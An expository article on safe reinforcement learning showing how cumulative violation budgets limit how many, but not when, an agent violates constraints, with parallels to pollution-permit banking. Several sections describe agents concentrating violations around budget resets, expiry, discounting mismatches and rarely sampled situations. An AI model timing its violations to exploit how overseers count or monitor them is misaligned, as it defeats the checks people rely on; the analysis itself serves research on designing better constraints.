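# Strategic timing of safety violations under cumulative budgets

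## What does a budget on violations limit, and what does it leave open?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn a task by trial and error and must keep some kind of harm or rule-breaking within a limit. The limit is usually a budget. A designer marks certain actions or states as unsafe, counts each occurrence as a violation, and caps the count, in total or on average. The cap limits how many violations the agent may commit, but not when. A vehicle that may break the speed limit for 365 minutes a year can do so for one minute every day, or for about six hours on a single day. Timing becomes strategic when the agent chooses when to commit violations based on how someone counts or monitors them. Environmental economists study a similar problem in cap-and-trade programmes, where firms hold a limited stock of pollution permits and decide when to use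 them.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. At step $t$ it observes the state of its surroundings, $s_t$, takes an action, $a_t$, and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, or return. One complete run of the task, from its start to its end or time limit, is an episode. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a second number at each step. This is the cost $c_t$, usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With $R$ for an episode's total reward, $C$ for its total cost and $d$ for the budget, the agent's problem is

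$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d,\qquad C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and $T$ is the number of time steps in an episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. In some of its tasks, a simulated robot runs, and each time step above a set speed counts as 1 toward the budget.

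Many training methods turn the budget into a penalty. They give the agent the reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ when the average cost exceeds the budget $d$ and lowering it when the average is below $d$. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the price of violating the constraint. At any given point in training, $\lambda$ is the same at every step and in every episode. Its adjustment depends only on the gap between average cost and budget, so, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, two policies with the same average cost get the same correction even if their costs are distributed differently.

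The mathematics shows where timing drops out. If $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Only the frequencies enter. A policy that reaches the same unsafe states equally often in a different order has the same expected cost.

### One average, many patterns

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the gap with a policy that runs for 100 episodes. Ninety episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100. The mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of the episodes average 100, four times the budget.

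Much more uneven policies also meet an average limit of 25 violations per episode. If one episode in forty contains a violation at each of its 1,000 steps and the other thirty-nine contain none, the mean is exactly 25. It is also possible for most episodes to exceed the limit slightly. If 96 episodes contain 26 violations each and four contain none, the mean is 24.96. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents* raises this problem for agents that serve separate requests, each with its own limit.

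An expected-cost limit can hide frequent individual violations, as that 2026 paper puts it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the limit also doesn't make any particular action safe, then proposes a check on each action.

Only a very small budget limits how many episodes contain a violation. The probability that an episode contains any violation can't exceed the expected number of violations in it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate two kinds of limit. With a budget of 0.05 expected violations per episode, at least 95% of episodes must contain no violations. The inequality gives no useful bound when the budget is 25, so every episode could contain a violation.

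### Stricter limits and the timing they permit

Researchers have formulated many alternatives to a limit on the expected total cost. The table lists each one with its limit set at a comparable level, for episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. It also gives a heavily concentrated pattern of violations that would still satisfy each limit.

| Limit on | Condition | A pattern that passes |
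|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 25$ | One episode in 40 has a violation at every step; the rest are clean |
| Long-run average | $\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c_t\right]\le 0.025$ | An unbroken run of violations of any finite length, then a rate of 0.025 or less |
| Share of costly episodes | $\Pr[C>25]\le 0.1$ | One episode in 10 has a violation at every step |
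| Tail cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le 25$ | One episode in 400 has a violation at every step; the rest are clean |
| Every episode | $\Pr[C\le 25]=1$ | 25 violations in a row in every episode |
| Every moment ("anytime") | $\Pr\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k}c_t\le 25\text{ for all }k\right]=1$ | 25 violations in a row in every episode |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le 0.025$ for all $t$ | One episode in 40 has a violation at every step; the rest are clean |
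| Every step | $c_t\le w$ for all $t$, with $w<1$ | None: the limit rules out every violation |

The long-run average suits tasks that never reset, such as running a network. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) define it in *ACPO* as shown in the table. Because the sum is divided by an ever larger $N$, a finite burst of violations does not affect the long-run average. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) measure violation over a finite stretch of learning as a signed sum, so steps below the permitted rate cancel steps above it. At a permitted rate of 0.025, 39 clean steps offset one violation, and 39,000 offset a thousand in a row.

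Many methods instead discount cost, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The budget then depends on timing, but it penalizes later violations less, which few overseers would want. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts for about 0.0066, so about 150 violations at that point use as much budget as one at the start. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that discounting steers training towards policies that are safe in the short term and unsafe later. The agent's reward is often discounted at the same rate, which makes late violations less attractive too. Even so, an overseer who counts every violation equally may get a far higher total than the discounted one.

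Tail cost, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst stated share of episodes. For a share $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With 100 episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, the calculation is simply the mean of the ten most costly ones. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use $\alpha$ for the confidence level instead, so their $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}$ is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ here. They also treat the chance constraint, which caps the share of episodes above a threshold and ignores how far above it they go. CVaR does register the size of the excess, but it is still an average: among 100 episodes, one that costs 250 and ninety-nine that cost nothing satisfy a tail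 limit of 25.

A cap on every episode removes such outliers but does not restrict the order of events within the episode. *SCPO* (2023), which proposes another training method, gives the example of a ten-step episode with a cap of 5, in which the agent has used the whole cap by step 5 and must then switch to the safe action. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that a cap on the total is equivalent to limiting each step to the budget that remains. When each violation counts as 1, that limit does not rule out any violation until the budget is used up.

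McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within budget at every moment. This differs from a cap on the final total only if costs can be negative. Refueling, for example, has a negative fuel cost, so a car could finish a trip within its fuel budget despite having run out halfway. If each violation costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the total never falls, so the two limits are equivalent. Unlike a budget on expected cost, both can require the agent to remember past costs. An optimal policy under an expected-cost budget doesn't need that memory, but McMahan and Zhu show that under an anytime limit, a policy without it can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The anytime limit therefore gives the agent a reason to track its remaining budget, which it can then use to time its violations.

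In principle, a limit on every step removes the freedom to choose when violations happen. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may release a glass only above a stable surface. A single lapse is irreversible, so a low average is not enough. But *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction impractical in random environments, where the cost of a step may have no upper bound. A common alternative is to limit the expected cost of each step. This keeps violations from being concentrated at particular steps on average, but they can still be concentrated in a few episodes. For example, if each violation has a cost of 1 and only one starting position in forty leads to violations, but at every step, the expected cost of each step is still 0.025.

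### Within an episode, across episodes, from training to use

Violations can be concentrated within an episode or across episodes, and a limit on one kind of concentration may not restrict the other. Within an episode, violations can bunch at particular steps. Across episodes, a few episodes can contain most of the violations, and those episodes can also occur close together. The mean and the CVaR do not depend on the order of episodes, so in the example of 100 episodes, both stay the same whether the ten bad ones are scattered or run from the 41st to the 50th.

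The longest scale is the agent's life, from the start of training to the end of its use. Wachi and colleagues observe that methods with cumulative limits usually aim for safety after convergence, once training has settled on a policy, while methods with per-step limits typically try to guarantee it during training as well. A budget on the finished policy therefore doesn't limit violations during training. McMahan and Zhu also describe work that bounds the total excess cost during training but places no requirement on the final policy.

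### Permitted, rewarded and strategic concentration

We can't tell from a cluster of violations alone what caused it. The ten episodes where violations clustered might have had harder starting positions. In that case, the budget permitted the clustering, but the agent's training need not have favoured it.

Under a budget, the best policy can be one that concentrates its violations in one context. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) construct such a case in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, with two equally likely contexts, A and B, and a 5% limit on the average violation rate. A risky plan earns 1.0 and causes a violation 60% of the time in either context. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and causes no violations in A, but causes one 10% of the time in B. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and is always safe. The best policy under the average limit uses the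 cautious plan throughout, which meets the 5% limit exactly and puts every violation in context B. If A were day and B night, all the violations would happen at night.

The pattern is uneven because a violation gains more reward in B than in A. In B, moving from deferral to the cautious plan adds 0.5 reward and 0.1 violations, or 5 reward per violation. In A, moving from the cautious plan to the risky one adds 0.2 reward and 0.6 violations, or about 0.33 reward per violation. An agent that held violations to 5% in each context by mixing plans at random could earn only about 0.68, less than the uneven pattern earns. An agent that knew nothing about oversight would therefore still arrive at the uneven pattern.

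Strategic timing also comes from the way violations are counted or monitored. Suppose the count resets at midnight and an agent with ten violations left uses them just before the reset because unused budget expires, even though the task offers no more at that hour than at any other. Moving the reset to noon without changing the task would test whether the reset or the task drives the timing. Strategic violations would move with the reset, while violations driven by the task would not. An agent's violations could follow the reset even if it had no explicit plan to evade oversight. Enforcement rules can also encourage strategic timing. McMahan and Zhu discuss a scheme that ends an episode once the agent exceeds its budget but lets it keep the reward earned so far, which they say encourages unsafe actions. Near the final step, the agent has almost no further reward to lose by being stopped,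 so it has the least reason to stay within its budget.

### Cap-and-trade as a source of evidence

Cap-and-trade programmes limit the total pollution from a group of firms. A regulator caps how much the firms together may emit over a period and issues a matching number of allowances, each a permit to emit one unit, such as a ton of carbon dioxide. Firms may trade allowances, so a firm that can cut its emissions cheaply can sell to one that can't. On the compliance date, each firm must hand over enough allowances to cover its past emissions. Many programmes let firms save unused allowances for later periods (banking), and some let them use later periods' allowances early (borrowing). A hot spot is a place or period with high pollution even though the firms meet the overall cap.

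Emissions allowances resemble a violation budget closely enough to be useful. The allowance price plays the same role as the multiplier, and a firm uses the same allowance for a ton emitted on a smoggy afternoon as for a ton emitted on a windy night. An expected-cost budget resembles free banking and borrowing across episodes, whereas a cap on every episode resembles allowances that expire. These programmes have also produced decades of emissions data from firms that had money at stake and a choice about timing. The main difference is that a firm can read the rules, see its balance and look up the compliance date, while an agent under an expected-cost budget may have no running count. The firms' record is therefore most informative about agents that can observe their remaining budget and when it resets.

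## When does the best policy under a budget concentrate its violations?

The best policy under a budget commits its violations when each one gains the most reward. It therefore concentrates them in time if the most rewarding opportunities are close together, or if one violation increases the reward from the next. Some ways of counting violations against the budget also favor violating late or all at once. If none of these conditions holds, many timings are equally good, and the theory doesn't predict which one an agent will learn.

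### The threshold rule

Let $g_t$ be the gain from a violation at step $t$, meaning the extra reward compared with the best safe action, and let $c_t$ be the cost of that violation. Suppose for now that a violation at one step does not affect gains or costs at any other. If the agent violates at step $t$ with probability $p_t$, its problem is to maximise $\sum_t p_t g_t$ while keeping $\sum_t p_t c_t$ within the budget $d$. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ to the budget gives the Lagrangian

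$$\sum_t p_t g_t-\lambda\Big(\sum_t p_t c_t-d\Big)=\lambda d+\sum_t p_t\,(g_t-\lambda c_t).$$

Each step now has a term of its own. If $g_t-\lambda c_t$ is positive, the best choice is $p_t=1$, and if it is negative, the best choice is $p_t=0$. The agent should therefore violate when

$$\frac{g_t}{c_t}>\lambda,$$

and abstain when the ratio is below $\lambda$. At equality it can do either. The right $\lambda$ is the one at which the agent uses exactly its budget, or zero if the agent has no use for the whole budget. A firm that compares the expense of cutting a ton of emissions with the price of a permit follows the same rule.

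The table applies the rule to five steps, with a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of two.

| Gains at steps 1 to 5 | Best steps for the two violations | Total gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 | 4 and 5 | 12 | Between 1 and 6 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1 and 5 | 12 | Between 1 and 6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Any two | 6 | 3 |

The first two rows have the same gains in a different order, but the rule puts the violations together in one row and as far apart as possible in the other. With equal gains, all ten pairs of steps are optimal. Four of those pairs are adjacent, so an agent that picked a pair at random would commit its violations back to back 40% of the time.

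In most tasks, a violation also changes what the agent can do afterwards. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) covers this case for rewards and costs averaged over the long run. It shows that three conditions are sufficient for a policy to be optimal. The policy meets the limit, the multiplier is zero if the policy leaves part of the limit unused, and in every state it reaches, the policy chooses the best action for the penalised reward, $r-\lambda c$, counting all later consequences. The threshold rule keeps its form, but $g_t$ and $c_t$ become the changes in all future reward and cost that the violation causes.

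### When one violation changes the value of the next

A robot that has to accelerate before it can break a speed limit loses some reward each time it starts speeding. Suppose each violation adds 3 to the reward, and starting each unbroken run of violations subtracts 2 from the reward but uses none of the budget. Two adjacent violations yield $3+3-2=4$, and two separate ones yield $3+3-4=2$. The best policy therefore puts them together, even though every step offers the same gain.

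Diminishing returns favor spreading violations out. If a violation normally gains 3 but gains only 1 straight after another, then without a start-up cost, two adjacent violations yield 4 and two separate ones yield 6. With a start-up cost of 2 for each run of violations, both timings yield 2. In general, bunching is better when the start-up cost it saves is larger than the gain it loses to repetition.

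Start-up costs have a stronger effect when the budget limits the average over episodes. A run of five violations yields $15-2=13$, or 2.6 per violation, compared with 2 per violation for a run of two. If the budget is an average of two violations per episode, the agent's best policy is to violate at all five steps in 40% of episodes and at none in the rest. This policy gains an average of 5.2 per episode, compared with 4 for two adjacent violations in every episode. It concentrates violations both within episodes and across them. If every episode were capped at two violations, the best policy would concentrate them only within episodes.

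### A solved case: radio power on a fading channel

A problem of the same form arises in radio, where a transmitter has a limit on its average power and the quality of its channel varies (fading). Goldsmith and Varaiya (1997), in *Capacity of Fading Channels with Channel Side Information*, worked out when the transmitter should use its power. Power corresponds to cost here, although using it is not a violation.

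Let $q$ be the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver would get at average power, and let $s$ be the power in use, as a multiple of the permitted average. The achievable data rate is proportional to $\log(1+sq)$. The transmitter maximises the average of this rate while the average of $s$ stays at or below 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $q/(1+sq)=\lambda$, and so

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\lambda}-\dfrac{1}{q}, & q\ge\lambda,\\[4pt] 0, & q<\lambda.\end{cases}$$

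The multiplier is a cutoff for $q$, and the transmitter sends nothing when $q$ is below it. Suppose $q$ is 4 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The cutoff is then about 0.44, so the transmitter sends nothing when $q$ is 0.2 and uses twice its average power when $q$ is 4. Each extra unit of power adds less than the one before, so the transmitter spreads its power over all the moments when $q$ is above the cutoff rather than putting it all into the best one.

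The formula depends only on how often each channel quality occurs, not on the order. If the channel changes slowly, the transmitter alternates between long silences and long bursts, and if it changes quickly, both are short. The average power and average rate are the same in either case. The result assumes that the transmitter knows the current quality exactly and without delay, and that the channel's statistics stay the same over time.

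Even when concentrating violations is optimal, the gain over spreading them evenly can be very small. In the two-quality example, concentrating power raises the data rate by about 23% over constant power. But when Goldsmith and Varaiya computed the rates for three standard models of fading, adapting power gave a negligible advantage, provided that the data rate followed the channel. In a task like that, an agent would lose almost nothing by spreading its violations evenly, so weak pressures elsewhere in training could determine when it commits them.

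### Policies with the same score

Ties are common under an expected-cost budget because expected reward, like expected cost, depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies, $x(s,a)$, are the policy's occupancy measure. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, characterises the occupancy measures that policies can achieve and so turns the CMDP into a linear program:

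$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

with further equations that make the number of visits to each state match the number of arrivals there. No variable in the program records which violations share an episode.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, explains why considering only policies without memory doesn't worsen the best achievable objective. For any policy that uses memory, one can build a memoryless policy that takes each action in each state with the same relative frequency. The post proves that the two policies have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and cost. The proof covers discounted sums with finitely many states and actions and a fixed distribution of starting states.

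Suppose a clean policy has a return of 50 and a cost of 0, a dirty policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 100, and the budget is 10. An agent that follows the dirty policy in a random 10% of episodes has an expected cost of 10 and an expected return of $0.9\times 50+0.1\times 90=54$. No other mixture of these two policies within the budget has a higher expected return. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a linear program for computing the best mixed policies, in which the agent draws a deterministic policy at random and then follows it.

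Whether the agent needs to mix whole episodes depends on the task. Suppose each episode has 100 steps, and a violation at any step adds 0.4 to the reward without changing anything else. An agent that violates at each step with probability 0.1 would have the same occupancy measure as one that violates at every step in one episode out of ten. Both would have a mean return of 54 and a mean of 10 violations per episode. But the first agent would commit about 10 violations in each episode, and its worst tenth of episodes would average around 15, compared with 100 for the second. A third agent that violates at only the first ten steps of every episode would also have a mean return of 54. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) point out in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that no statistic that is linear in the occupancy measure can separate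 an objective for each episode from an objective for the average. A plot of mean return against mean violations shows only such statistics, so it cannot separate them either.

Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. If that state comes at the start of an episode and one action leads to a long series of violations, a single random choice decides whether the whole episode follows that course. If the state recurs throughout the episode, repeated random choices spread the violations out.

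The multiplier does not determine the policy either. In the clean-and-dirty example its value is $(90-50)/100=0.4$, which gives the always-clean and always-dirty policies the same penalised return of 50. An agent that maximises penalised return could therefore follow either policy or any mix of the two, but only some of these choices meet the budget. The 2020 post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random.

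Training with an adjustable multiplier can turn this tie into bursts of violations. Suppose the agent switches completely to the better policy after every adjustment. A round of dirty behaviour exceeds the budget by 90 and raises the multiplier in proportion, while a round of clean behaviour stays 10 under it and lowers the multiplier by a ninth as much. The process settles into about one dirty round in ten, which meets the budget on average over training, although no single policy uses exactly the budget. Real training changes policies gradually, so this is a limiting case, and only experiments with trained agents can show how close real training comes to it.

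### How the counting of cost affects timing

In the examples so far, a violation uses the same amount of budget whenever it happens. Under long-run averages, discounting, thresholds or expiry dates, the amount depends on when the violation happens, so an agent can gain by choosing the timing.

*Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) proves that average cost depends only on a policy's limiting behaviour, so a finite burst of violations does not affect the long-run average. The result requires the agent to settle, under any stationary policy, into a single set of recurring states within a finite expected time, so a burst must not trap it in worse states. It also requires the long-run frequencies to add up to one. This fails in a task that never revisits a state, because every frequency tends to zero even if each step costs 1.

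If reward is also a long-run average, the burst brings no lasting benefit, because the extra reward disappears from the average too. If reward is a total and only cost is an average, the burst increases the reward without increasing the average cost. Averages also permit long alternations, since nine clean cycles followed by one dirty cycle have the same average as 9,000 clean cycles followed by 1,000 dirty ones. Altman and Shwartz, in *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*, describe optimal policies that alternate between deterministic ones, switching when the process reaches a chosen state.

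With a cost discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 uses about 5% as much of the budget as the same violation at the start. But if the reward has the same discount factor, the condition for violating becomes $\gamma^t g_t>\lambda\gamma^t c_t$. The $\gamma^t$ cancels, so discounting gives the agent no net reason to wait. The algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested train their estimates of future reward and future cost on discounted targets, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals.

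Unequal discounting does reward delay. If $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor for reward and $\gamma_c$ the one for cost, the agent should violate when

$$\frac{g_t}{c_t}>\lambda\left(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\right)^t.$$

With $\gamma_r=0.999$ and $\gamma_c=0.99$, the threshold at step 300 is about 7% of its initial value, so violations that were not worthwhile early become worthwhile later. The best policy therefore depends on time as well as state. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if at least one policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy may vary with time at first but is stationary and deterministic after a certain step.

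McMahan and Zhu point out that a limit on the share of episodes that exceed a threshold number of violations gives an agent that has crossed the threshold a reason to keep violating. Suppose every violation gains 1, episodes have 1,000 steps, and at most 10% of episodes may contain more than 25 violations. The best policy violates at every step in a tenth of its episodes and exactly 25 times in each of the others, for an average of 122.5 violations per episode. Every step offers the same gain, so the concentration comes entirely from the limit, which treats all episodes with more than 25 violations alike.

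When an unused budget expires, the best policy can concentrate violations at the end of an episode. Suppose an agent may commit at most one violation in a five-step episode, with no carry-over. At each step the gain from violating is 6 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, and the agent learns the gain only when the step arrives. At step 5 it should accept either gain, which is worth 1.5 on average, so at step 4 it should turn down a gain of 1. Waiting is worth 1.95 at step 3, 2.36 at step 2 and 2.72 at step 1, so it should turn down a gain of 1 at those steps too. In about 66% of episodes, no gain of 6 appears in the first four steps and the agent commits its violation at step 5. Each earlier step has at most a 10% chance of a violation.

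The rush occurs only if the agent can see the clock and its remaining budget, is uncertain about later gains, and loses any unused budget when the episode ends. If the agent knew all five gains in advance, it would apply the threshold rule and the expiry would make no difference. The rush also disappears if the limit of one violation per episode applies to the average across episodes. The agent would then take every gain of 6, which uses half the budget on average, and could use the other half on gains of 1 at any step.

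### Why a constrained optimum can look wrong from a later state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail under a limit on expected frequencies, even when only one policy is optimal.

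Chong and colleagues work through his example. Half the time, the process enters a region where 20% of steps are violations whatever the agent does. The other half, it reaches a state where the agent chooses between a region that pays $10 a step and one that pays $20 a step but has violations on 10% of steps. The limit on violations is 12.5% of steps. Choosing the $20 region would bring the expected rate to $(20+10)/2=15$%, so the agent must take the $10 region. Yet an agent that started at the point of choice would take the $20 region, since 10% is within the limit. The violations in the 20% region count against the agent even after it can no longer go there. Chong and colleagues show that the optimal policy solves a problem at the later state with a tighter limit of 5%.

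The same arithmetic can also loosen the limit in rare situations and concentrate violations there. Suppose the budget is an average of 10 violations per episode, and 99% of episodes contain 9. The remaining 1% can then contain 109 each, because the slack of 1 in each ordinary episode adds up to 99 for each rare one. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who limits the expected risk of going broke and might win a lottery. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because such an unlikely event hardly affects the expected risk. An optimal agent may therefore behave worst in the situations an overseer is least likely to sample, but only if violations gain enough reward there.

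Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call a related behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover in a cave can take tunnel A, which offers a higher reward but may be rocky, or tunnel B. Rocks cause a cost of 10, and the budget for expected cost is 5. After a sensor reading that makes tunnel A 80% likely to be rocky, the expected cost of entering it is 8, but the optimal policy still enters. The opposite reading was equally likely and would have made the expected cost 2, so the expected cost before the reading is 5, which meets the budget.

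If the rover instead re-planned after the bad reading, with the full budget of 5 still available, it would choose tunnel B. In a simplified version of the example, always keeping to tunnel A earns 12 and choosing tunnel B at the start earns 10, but heading for A and then re-planning earns less than either. So an agent that re-plans can avoid the flagrant violation and still do worse than one that committed to the safer route from the start.

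Haviv proposes applying the limit to each run of the process separately. That would rule out squandering the lottery money, but no policy could meet the limit in his example, because half of all runs end in the region with 20% violations. Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only what a decision can still affect. With separate limits on the $10 and $20 regions, the agent would choose the $20 region from either starting point.

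Ho and colleagues instead require the cost so far plus the expected future cost to stay within the original budget after every history. This rules out tunnel A after the bad reading, since 8 exceeds 5. The remaining budget $d_t$ follows the rule

$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $c_t$ is the expected cost of the action at step $t$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, any budget that the agent leaves unspent grows at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, an untouched budget of 10 becomes about 27 after 100 steps, so an agent that waits may commit 27 violations in a row where it could have committed only 10 at the start.

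## What does the theory of pollution permits say about timing?

In economists' models of permit markets, firms shift pollution towards the present because money earns interest, and towards periods when cutting pollution would be expensive. The timing depends on when a permit is valid, but usually not on when firms hand it over. The resulting pattern minimizes firms' costs, but not always the harm to people who breathe the air.

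### Why the price of a permit rises with interest

Pollution permits that firms can save for later resemble oil in the ground, since a unit used today can't be used later. In *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, Hasegawa and Salant (2015) quote this comparison from a 1985 book by Thomas Tietenberg and survey the models that followed. A permit's owner can sell it now and earn interest on the money, or keep it in the hope of a higher price.

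Suppose a permit costs 50 dollars today and money earns 5% a year. If traders expect a price of 55 next year, they buy permits now, which pushes today's price up. If they expect 51, they sell now and put the money in the bank, which pushes today's price down. Today's price stops moving when the price expected next year is 5% higher, which is 52.50 for a 50-dollar permit. Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling.

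The rule holds throughout only if firms can both bank permits for later use and borrow against future ones. Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, found that firms are willing to bank permits if the price rises at the rate of interest, but not if it rises more slowly. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, showed that the price rises at the rate of interest if firms can borrow permits, and more slowly whenever they would like to borrow but can't.

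Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, puts both cases into one equation. Each firm cuts its emissions until the cost of cutting one more ton, its marginal abatement cost, equals the price of a permit. If $m_t$ is that cost in year $t$ and $r$ is the interest rate, then

$$m_{t+1}=(1+r)\,m_t-\mu_t .$$

The term $\mu_t$ is zero while firms are carrying permits forward. It is positive when they have no permits left to carry and would borrow if they were allowed to.

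Schennach studied the US Acid Rain Program, which capped sulfur dioxide from power plants in a first phase that began in 1995 and became stricter in 2000. Firms that foresee the change bank permits during the first phase. The permit price rises at the rate of interest until they have used up the bank, some time after 2000. Emissions fall steadily over this period if demand for electricity is constant, but may rise at first if demand grows. Firms that expect cheaper ways of cutting pollution emit more now and cut more later. *The efficiency and robustness of allowance banking* (2007) found that actual banking was reasonably efficient over the programme's first eight years.

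### Two periods and 100 permits

A small example shows how much each of these forces can matter. Suppose firms have 100 permits to cover two periods, and would emit 100 tons in each period if there were no limit. When they emit $e$ tons, their marginal abatement cost is $100-e$ dollars. With 5% interest between the periods, and free banking and borrowing, Hotelling's rule and the cap give

$$100-e_2=1.05\,(100-e_1),\qquad e_1+e_2=100.$$

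In the solution, firms emit 51.2 tons in the first period and 48.8 in the second, while the price rises from 48.8 to 51.2. Interest moves only 1.2 tons into the first period, which saves firms less than 0.1% of total cost compared with an even split.

If there is no interest and uncontrolled emissions in the second period would be 140 tons, the marginal abatement cost in that period becomes $140-e_2$. Firms equalise the two marginal costs, so $100-e_1=140-e_2$, and they emit 30 tons in the first period and 70 in the second. The price is 70 in both periods. The saving over an even split is about 7.5%.

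The second case resembles a hot summer, when people run air conditioners and power plants burn more fuel. Cutting emissions is harder then, so firms cut more in the cool period and save their permits for the hot one, without needing to think about the regulator. A cap on total emissions rewards firms for concentrating emissions in the hot period because a permit is worth more then.

The table shows how limits on banking and borrowing change the result when the regulator issues 50 permits in each period.

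| Uncontrolled emissions (tons) | Interest | Rule | Emissions (tons) | Permit price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 100 | 5% | Borrowing allowed | 51.2, then 48.8 | 48.8, then 51.2 |
| 100, then 100 | 5% | No borrowing | 50, then 50 | 50, then 50 |
| 100, then 140 | None | Banking allowed | 30, then 70 | 70, then 70 |
| 100, then 140 | None | No banking | 50, then 50 | 50, then 90 |
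| 140, then 100 | None | Borrowing allowed | 70, then 30 | 70, then 70 |
| 140, then 100 | None | No borrowing | 50, then 50 | 90, then 50 |

A ban on borrowing keeps firms from concentrating emissions in the first period but not in the second, because they can still save permits for later. Its effect also depends on when the regulator issues the permits. In the first example, if the regulator banned borrowing and issued 70 permits in the first period and 30 in the second, firms would still save 18.8 permits and emit 51.2 tons in the first period and 48.8 in the second. If the regulator issued 30 and then 70, firms could emit only 30 tons in the first period. Schennach similarly argues that the schedule of permits within the first phase of the Acid Rain Program is irrelevant as long as firms never run out.

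### When the cheapest timing does more harm

The models so far minimise the cost of meeting a cap and leave out the damage that pollution does. That is reasonable if only the cumulative total matters. But the harm from some pollutants, such as those that form smog, depends on how much is in the air at the time. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable Permits for the Control of Environmental-Pollution*, studied this kind of damage and found that firms that can shift emissions between periods will often cause too much damage in early periods and correspondingly too little in later ones.

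To see why, suppose that $e$ tons in a period do $e^2/2$ dollars of damage, so that one more ton does $e$ dollars of harm. Society should cut emissions until the cost of cutting another ton equals the harm that ton would do. With the original abatement costs, this means $100-e=e$, so the best level is 50 tons in every period. Interest doesn't change this, because each period's costs and damage depend only on that period's emissions. But firms that can borrow would emit 51.2 and 48.8 tons, or about 73 and 27 if the two periods were 20 years apart. Hasegawa and Salant report that Kling and Rubin suggest a cap with free timing could even leave society worse off than no regulation.

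Kling and Rubin's remedy is an exchange rate between current and future permits. With 5% interest, a firm that banks one permit gets back 1.05 permits a year later, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. If the price stays at $50, the 1.05 permits are worth $52.50, the same amount the firm would have if it had sold the original permit and earned interest on the money. Firms then gain nothing by moving permits through time, so the price and emissions stay constant.

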